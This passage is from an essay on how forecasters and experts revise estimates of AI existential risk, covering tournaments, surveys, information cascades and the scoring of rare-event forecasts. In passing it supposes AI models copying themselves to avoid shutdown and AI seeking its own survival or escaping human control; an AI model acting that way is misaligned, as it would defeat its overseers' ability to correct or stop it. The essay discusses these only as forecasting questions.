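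At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without giving a date or mentioning extinction. Lists of P(doom)s nonetheless include his figure beside other people's estimates of extinction. On a podcast in 2023, he had given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He said this included faults in the AI itself, misuse by people or states, conflicts that AI provokes, and society's failure to cope.

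Press coverage makes this mistake easy to make. A September 2026 Axios article begins with researchers who calculate the risk of human extinction, then in the next sentence gives odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for "AI catastrophe". A reader might therefore take Amodei's 25% as his estimate of the chance that everyone dies. His words imply only that his estimate for extinction is no higher than 25%, and it could be 1%. The two statements also don't show that he grew more worried between 2023 and 2025, since 25% was already within his earlier range.

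## Arguments, events and other people's opinions

People also revise their estimates in response to other people. Someone may hear a new argument, which they can check for themselves. They may learn that an informed person is worried, which is evidence if that person knows something they don't. But people also drift towards the views of those around them, come to believe what they hear often, and seek out people who already agree with them. These three tendencies work the same way whether or not AI is dangerous.

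Forecasters in the XPT argued about whether an opinion counts as evidence. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the tournament's organisers recalled an expert basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster objected that this was "just an opinion that you're deferring to", and they made no progress.

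Ord's opinion is evidence of danger only to the extent that he would be less likely to hold it if the danger were small. Suppose a careful researcher has a 60% chance of reaching a high estimate in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one. A high estimate from that researcher then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles a reader's odds. But a reader who has already worked through Ord's reasons and adjusted her estimate should not also double her odds because he believes them. His opinion is further evidence for her only if he knows things he left out of the book or judges such arguments better than she does.

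### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case at a public event at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

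About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They picked one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. Another 29 raised their estimates and six lowered theirs. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

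| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the arguments, because newcomers heard more that was new to them. But conformity could also produce it, since newcomers have the least reason to resist a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience. The fall among experts comes from two people.

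Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, which they take as a sign of real belief updating. The rise in confidence doesn't rule out conformity either, because learning that others agree can make people more confident without giving them new information about AI.

The study had no control group, such as people who heard a sceptic or a talk on another subject. The audience answered again immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. Soares was the speaker, an author of the book and one of the study's investigators. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median was already 50% before anyone spoke, ten times the median AI researchers gave to a similarly worded question in 2023. The question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the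 later median of 70% is not an overall P(doom).

By the average rule, a person who expects a talk to raise her estimate should raise it before she goes. The audience knew that Soares would argue for danger, so their estimates should have risen only if his case was stronger than they expected, and fallen if it was weaker. We can't tell from one evening whether they broke this rule, because they all heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected. If newcomers left almost every such talk more worried and almost every sceptic's talk less worried, they would be giving too much weight to the most recent speaker.

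### Four months of paid argument

The XPT gave people much longer to persuade one another. Between June and October 2022, experts and superforecasters explained their forecasts to teammates online, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their comments most useful. One of the clearest shifts was in forecasts of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' forecast fell from 6% in private at the start to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

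The gap therefore fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Both groups had lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters ended slightly further from the experts' original position. If argument caused the convergence, it persuaded only the experts.

Karger doubts that it did. He told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that the experts may have been responding to news about growing attention to AI safety. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the group's median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

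Some participants did learn from each other. Karger saw people revise a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. One participant had told him it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey also complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions, which left little time for the few that mattered most.

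In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and their current credences are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. This makes the lasting disagreement look strange. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say it would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on distant questions where events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, as we might expect of people who mostly talk to others who share their worry.

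Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, however, if people start from different priors, and a later project suggests that these two camps did.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They asked each participant to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view, and looked for observations that might settle their disagreement.

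The table shows their estimates that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. One had thought further about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most two or three of the six can have changed their minds about the danger because of an argument they heard in the project.

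One of the three who cited the public response lowered his or her estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had just issued a public warning. Someone who hadn't known that these people were worried would have had a reason to raise an estimate after the same warning. This participant already knew they were worried, and learned from the warning that society was more likely to act on that worry. How another person's opinion should change an estimate depends on what one had expected that person to say.

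In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side stated them. But they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity was unlikely to disappear within decades. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

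Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A sceptic who raises her estimate for 2100 might therefore have changed her mind about when AI will become dangerous, rather than whether it will.

### What they said would change their minds

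The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two camps closer together. The best candidate was a finding that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, which the median concerned participant thought 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair's risk estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

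The expected narrowing is so small partly because the sceptics thought the finding very unlikely, even though it would raise their median estimate tenfold. If such a finding did appear, a sceptic who stayed at 0.1% would be breaking a commitment made in advance, and one who went to 20% would need a further reason for so large a rise.

Other people's opinions were among the most informative events for both camps. The table gives the median answers to two questions, each about whether a group would change its mind on AI risk by 2030.

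| Who changes their mind | Camp | Chance given | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

The sceptics saw a 5% chance that superforecasters would change their minds, in which case their own estimate would rise to 1%. That possibility contributes 0.05 percentage points, or roughly half, of their overall estimate of about 0.1%. By contrast, the median sceptic would stay at 0.1% whether or not alignment researchers changed their minds.

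People might follow their peers to fit in, or because they expect their peers to have noticed something important. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but did not test it. Even if it is right, superforecasters who all wait for each other to revise their estimates may ignore evidence that should have led them to revise. Once a few do revise, the rest may follow without any new evidence.

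### How ten opinions can count as two

Suppose ten researchers decide in turn whether to sign a warning about AI. Each starts with even odds that AI is dangerous and has a private clue that is right two times in three, so its likelihood ratio is 2. Each can also see who signed earlier.

The first researcher's clue points to danger, so she signs. The second's does too, so he also signs. (Had his clue pointed to safety, the two clues would have cancelled out, and we can assume he would have followed his own.) The third sees two signatures, which make the odds 4 to 1 for danger. Even if her own clue points to safety, it only halves these odds to 2 to 1, so she signs. Everyone after her reasons the same way and signs, whatever their clues.

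Once the first two researchers have signed, the other eight would sign whether or not AI was dangerous, which economists call an information cascade. Those eight signatures therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1. If AI is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two clues are both misleading, and then all ten researchers will sign.

The table shows how much ten researchers' signatures should change an outsider's initial estimate of 5%, depending on how the researchers reached their views. In the last row, all ten rely only on the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.

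| Basis of the ten signatures | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate clues | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 98% |
| Two clues, then eight followers | 2 × 2 = 4 | 17% |
| One shared report | 2 | 9.5% |

Every researcher in the cascade behaves sensibly, but an outsider who counts ten signatures as ten pieces of evidence is making a mistake. He can learn more from a refusal to sign than from another signature, because someone who breaks with the group probably has strong evidence of her own, or at least unusual confidence in it.

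Real experts usually share some of their evidence and not all of it. For numerical estimates, statisticians can measure the overlap by the correlation ρ between people's errors. If *n* people are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten people whose opinions have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent opinions (10/5.5). Adding more people barely helps, because at that correlation even a thousand count as fewer than two.

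We don't know how correlated AI experts' opinions are, but there are reasons to think the correlation is substantial. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the XPT report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worried people may join such a community, and its members may make one another more worried. Superforecasters also share habits, such as relying on how often similar events have happened, which could lead them all to miss the same unprecedented danger. It therefore helps to ask what evidence each person has that the others lack before counting how many agree.

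### Deferring without counting twice

In 2023, Scott Alexander considered on Astral Codex Ten whether the XPT should change his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. He had put it at 33%, while the tournament's groups gave figures between about 0.3% and 5%. He thought deferring to experts was usually wise, and he would want a person who doubts vaccines to do it. But McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments made him trust their conclusion less. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

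The low estimates of capable forecasters gave Alexander a reason to lower his own estimate, but what he heard about their reasoning was a reason to lower it by less. A person who looks only at other people's conclusions will miss evidence about how they reached them.

He also considered acting on the experts' view while continuing to report his own, so that other people would not "double-update". Suppose that Ann privately believes 2% and Ben 30%. Each hears the other's estimate, moves halfway towards it and announces 16%. A reader who sees only the announcements will think that two people have independently reached the same answer, although their private estimates differ by a factor of 15. If she then averages their 16% with Ben's earlier 30%, she counts Ben's estimate twice, because the 16% already includes it.

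People can avoid this by giving both numbers. In 2024, Hinton gave his own estimate and a lower one that took other people's opinions into account. Anyone combining his view with those of other experts should start from the first number, because the second already includes some of their views.

### Hearing the same argument again

A person can also count one argument several times. Suppose an argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise her estimate from 5% to 7.3%. She reads it in a book, then hears it on a podcast, from a friend, in a newspaper and at a talk. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, her estimate will reach 29%.

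She is unlikely to do this on purpose, but she may not recognize the same argument if she hears it on a podcast as a story about a company and then reads it in a newspaper as a story about evolution. Repetition alone also makes claims more believable. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after encountering them several times, whether or not they were true.

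Hearing an argument again can justify revising an estimate if a person understands it better the second time, or learns that a critic she respects has failed to answer it. Either reason usually justifies a much smaller change than the argument itself did. A dated list of the arguments she has already taken into account would help her tell new reasons from repeated ones.

The people around her affect which arguments she hears repeatedly. Someone who joins an AI safety group may hear nine arguments that AI is dangerous for every one that it isn't, and someone who joins an AI start-up may hear the reverse. Neither ratio is strong evidence of which arguments exist or how good they are. If she could have predicted the ratio before joining, it should not change her estimate, though an unexpectedly strong argument should.

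### Why people who know the arguments worry more

Experts who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of several concepts. One was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

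Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a sceptic who reads it and becomes worried has learned something. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried from the start. Half of them study the subject, compared with 5% of the other 900, and nobody changes their mind. Then 50 of the 95 people who know the arguments (53%) will be worried, compared with 50 of the 905 who don't (5.5%).

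Field's recruitment method could strengthen this effect. About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI risk, and they knew the concepts and worried about the danger. In the survey, the most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, but that argument would be as weak as the one about ignorance of safety research.

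As part of his survey, Field ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, including a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and the alarming readings had much the same effect as the magazine article.

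This counts against the idea that a few pages of argument will make most sceptics worried. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of study, and only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each. Among the Harvard audience, an hour did shift many newcomers' estimates, and people who knew the arguments well had started with about the same estimates as those who didn't. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the audience probably didn't include the unworried people who had never heard the arguments. A fairer test would follow students required to study the cases for and against danger as part of a course, and record their estimates before the course, at the end and a year later.

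## Why forecasts of a rare catastrophe are hard to score

Following students through such a course would show how far their estimates moved, but not whether they became more accurate. Researchers can check forecasts of elections or benchmark results against the outcome. They may never be able to do this for an AI catastrophe, because it might not happen and, in the worst case, would leave nobody alive to check the forecasts.

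### How scoring works

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated.

Forecasters also score better if they can tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score for a single forecast p is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster expects her best score on either if she states the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is 10% and states p, her expected Brier score is 10% × (1 − p)² + 90% × p², which is lowest when p is 10%.

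Suppose Clara gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance per decade and Omar gives it 10%. The table shows their scores for one decade.

| Forecast | Brier, quiet decade | Brier, catastrophe | Log, quiet decade | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Omar, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |

Even if Omar is right that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% per decade, Clara's lower estimate has a 90% chance of scoring better over the next decade. After thirty years, there is still a 73% chance that no catastrophe has happened and that she is ahead.

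### What a quiet decade is worth

Clara gave a decade without a catastrophe a 99% chance and Omar gave it 90%, so a quiet decade favours Clara's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A reader who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now give Clara's 52%. If the risk stays constant, the ratio after n quiet decades is 1.1ⁿ, which takes 314 years to reach 20. A catastrophe would favour Omar's view by a ratio of 10, about as much as 24 quiet decades would favour Clara's.

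Asking about many rare events at once is a faster way to test a forecaster, but the test may need more events than people expect. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 262 unrelated events, and we reject her figure if six or more happen. If she is right, we will wrongly reject it just under 5% of the time. If the true chance of each event is 3%, we will catch her error about 80% of the time. Asking the same 262 questions at a rate of one per decade would take 2,620 years.

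Questions about AI are also related, because a single breakthrough or law can affect many of them. If every pair of events had a correlation of just 0.01, 262 questions would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, according to the formula for overlapping opinions.

A forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have a good record. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier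 score.

That comparison makes the task harder than necessary. If both people answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event that improbable, about 1,000 are enough. But in practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can be sure of choosing only such questions.

Researchers can score forecasts of rare events in a simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models on simulated worlds and selects the improbable events before drawing any outcome. This order matters because scoring only the extreme events that happened rewards people who exaggerate. The paper also cites earlier research showing that good calibration on questions in general doesn't carry over well to rare events. A person's record of forecasting elections is therefore weak evidence that her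 1% estimate of an AI catastrophe is well calibrated.

### Survival as evidence

People can score a forecast of human extinction only while extinction hasn't happened. Anyone who gave a low estimate will therefore look right whenever someone checks, whether the risk was 1% a decade or 50%.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can be evidence about a danger, even though nobody could have observed anything else. A prisoner hears fifty marksmen fire and finds that they have all missed. He would not be alive to notice if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Before they fired he expected to die, so he has learned something by surviving. By contrast, a journalist who interviews only the survivors of firing squads will always hear that the marksmen missed, however deadly firing squads are. She can't work out the danger unless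 she knows how many prisoners faced one.

A person who writes down a forecast today and is alive in ten years can count a quiet decade as evidence at its ordinary likelihood ratio of 1.1. The argument that humanity has come through every danger so far is subject to a selection effect, because a species that died out would have no one to make it. Philosophers disagree about how much a long history of survival shows.

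This problem almost disappears if most people would survive the catastrophe. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, nine people in ten would survive to see it. In that case, counting only what a survivor could have observed lowers the ratio for a quiet decade just slightly, from 1.10 to 1.09.

### Smaller disasters

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting precursor events, which are smaller, observable harms that bear on the chance of a larger one. One example, from a LEAP question, is an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters think such an event, if it happens at all, is equally likely to come before or after 2035.

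The outcome will be weak evidence of who understands AI risk. It will favour the experts' figure over the public's by a ratio of 1.8 if the event happens by 2050, and the public's over the experts' by 1.7 if it doesn't. It will hardly distinguish experts from superforecasters, although the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed widely in the XPT. LEAP's forecasters thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and a power grid failure would be poor evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

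A precursor closer to catastrophe may be too rare to help score forecasts. The biosecurity experts put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% with more capable AI. If no such epidemic occurred, it would take about 250 years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Even with a good count of small disasters, forecasters still have to estimate how often large ones happen. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody knows a similar law for AI. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 50 people happen once every five years. An accident that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times that many people. If accidents become rarer in proportion to the number of deaths, one of that size would happen every 80 million years, but if they become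 rarer in proportion to the square root of that number, one would happen every 20,000 years. Both assumptions fit the same count of small accidents. A small disaster could also change the actual frequency by leading governments to impose protective rules.

Past accidents are no guide to a kind of disaster that doesn't also happen on a smaller scale. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This may reveal dangers that forecasters had overlooked. However, the underwriters would still be guessing, and a long list of vivid scenarios could push the total estimate too high, as can happen whenever a question is split into specific cases.

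### Near-term accuracy and long-run estimates

If people who forecast the next few years accurately tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than other forecasters, that would be a reason to trust their estimates more. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a first test of this using the XPT's 38 resolved questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

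There could still be a weak link in either direction. If the comparison covered nearly all of the 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to rule out chance at the usual significance level. Luck also affects scores based on 38 questions. If it accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 and would probably go unnoticed. A strong link would almost certainly have shown up, so neither worried people nor sceptics can claim that the better forecasters clearly shared their view.

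Group accuracy doesn't resolve the question either. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain, while an educated sample of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about improbable events that did not happen. Someone who always expects the status quo can do well on such questions but would forecast badly if AI changed the world abruptly.

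The choice of questions also affected which group looked better. The experts did better on the four questions about AI progress, but the superforecasters were closer on the 2024 cost of green hydrogen. Their median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. A tournament with more AI questions might have put the experts ahead. AI questions are arguably more relevant, but four are too few to rank the groups.

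More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the actual number will not help decide between them.

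Better questions might help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw up networks of linked questions to find the most informative ones. But the earlier project with sceptics and worried participants had searched for such questions with little success.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's judgement when there is no outcome to score them against. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate groups, and score each person on how closely she predicts the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if she expects the other group to research the question carefully, she can best predict their answer by giving her own best estimate of the truth.

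They illustrate the danger with three people estimating how many will die in pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize if they all give the same answer, whichever it is. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The method therefore depends on participants trusting one another to do the work.

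Karger and his co-authors tested the method on ten questions about topics such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, with answers due within weeks. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One competed for prizes based on the Brier score, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel. The third group was unscored and had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean. Lower numbers are better.

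| Basis of the prize | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No accuracy prize | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first measure shows no real difference between the two kinds of prize, and the second shows a small advantage for the Brier score. So rewarding people for predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate them about as well as rewarding them for predicting what actually happens. But anyone could look up recent figures on these questions, and the panel had an established record on similar ones, which no panel has on AI catastrophe.

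Reciprocal scoring could also reward people for hiding what they believe. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 10% but expects the panel's median to be 2%. In Karger and colleagues' model she cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so her best answer is:

forecast = (α × 10% + π × 2%) / (α + π)

She says 6% if the weights are equal and 2% if she cares only about the prize. This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes that everyone's private information is unbiased, so her guess at the panel's answer is the same as her guess at the truth. People who disagree about AI risk usually reject that assumption, because each side thinks the other is biased. Published medians from earlier tournaments also give everyone an obvious number to aim for. Someone whose estimate moves towards such a median under reciprocal scoring may have changed only her view of what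 others will say, so organisers should also ask for her own belief.

In the XPT, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts and would have lost points for it even if they were right about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that these methods would be well worth using even if they improved foresight only one to five years ahead.

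### AI forecasters

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. AI estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as AIRO's, therefore come from systems with a tested record. But it is as uncertain for an AI model as for a superforecaster whether that record predicts accuracy on a rare event decades away.

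Their record is weakest on AI progress, the subject that matters most here. Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In one of his examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will probably also underestimate the dangers of rapid progress. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, AI models set the upper ends of their ranges too low when they looked further ahead, the kind of error that makes people miss extreme outcomes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions.

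AI forecasters are also hard to test on long horizons. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that a model has probably memorised events from before its training ended, and that testing it on later events means waiting for them to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how likely each outcome was and what the decision caused. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment may still show how much accuracy AI models lose on conditional questions.

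Revisions are easier to study in AI forecasters than in people, because researchers can give a model the same evidence with and without one news report and repeat each version many times. The average difference between the two versions is the report's effect on the model's estimate, and the variation among identical runs is noise. Researchers can't do this with a person, who cannot forget the report and start again. The test would show how a model revises its estimate, but not whether the estimate is right.

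### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think that P(doom) estimates are too poorly founded to be worth revising. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as an insurer does with records of similar drivers, with a theory, as an astronomer does with physics, or with her own track record. AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted theory, and forecasters' track records come from other kinds of questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The essay concludes that such numbers are guesses, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on them.

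In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *#18 David Thorstad*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that superforecasters' success at predicting one or two years ahead gives no reason to trust them about the distant future. He expects estimates based on little information to vary widely, and they do. He adds that if the true risk is tiny, averaging will exaggerate it, because estimates can be far too high but only slightly too low. If nine people correctly say 0.01% and one says 10%, their average is about 1%, a hundred times too high. However, the median is still 0.01%, and most of the tournament figures are medians. Widely varying estimates also show only that most people must be far from the truth. Some could have good reasons that the others lack.

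Thorstad also describes what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change and found that each was unlikely to end humanity, so people who still thought the total risk was high moved their concern to dangers that nobody can measure, such as future AI. Suppose a woman gives extinction a 10% chance, with 2% for each of five causes, and then learns that four of them can't cause it. Ruling out those four removes 8 of every 100 outcomes she had imagined, and extinction happens in 2 of the remaining 92, so her total should fall to about 2.2%. It should stay at 10% only if she has separate evidence that something will probably cause extinction. Anyone who raises their estimate for AI because other dangers have turned out to be small should say what that evidence is.

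Forecasters can compare a rare catastrophe with other cases, so the objection that it has no comparable cases is weaker than it sounds. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens or hundreds of possible comparisons and reported the lowest and highest estimates as well as several averages. Choosing among them is still a matter of judgement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that every such estimate contains some invented numbers, but that some parts may rest on data and people should keep track of which are which. Doing so also helps in assessing a revision, because a change in a measured part is easier to justify than a change in an invented one.

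Thorstad says many philosophers would use a range of probabilities when evidence is thin, and that professional long-term planners often prefer scenarios with no probabilities at all. A range can still be updated on evidence. If someone's range is 0.1% to 10% and they see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, Bayes' rule moves the range to about 0.4% to 31%, and a critic can check whether both ends moved. But a range that wide is almost impossible to prove wrong, and the person who holds it can quote the bottom to one audience and the top to another. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord compromised by giving single numbers but saying, as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that they were meant "to show the right order of magnitude". By that standard, a move from 10% to 15% is too small to be meaningful.

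The main reply to the sceptics is that people who decide what to do about AI rely on a probability whether they state one or not. Ezra Karger made this point to Rodriguez and Harris, while admitting that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very improbable events. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the risk is above:

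$1 billion / (10% × $100 trillion) = 0.01%

A government that refuses a measure is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it, unless it has other objections. Deciding requires comparing the risk with some threshold, but making a decision doesn't mean that anyone knows the risk accurately. For a costlier measure, the threshold could fall in the middle of the range that experts dispute.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticises people who give a bold claim about the far future a 1% chance without much argument, then point out that 1% is enough to make the stakes enormous. Countless bold claims about the future exclude one another, so most must have probabilities far below 1%. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. A person who began at 1% because it sounded modest should not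 treat that number as a considered estimate when she later revises it.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events and that forecasts of AI milestones are useful. Thorstad, when pressed, put existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, so he too finds some estimates more reasonable than others. Anyone who accepts that some estimates are more reasonable can also ask whether a change in an estimate was reasonable.

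### Checking the process before the outcome

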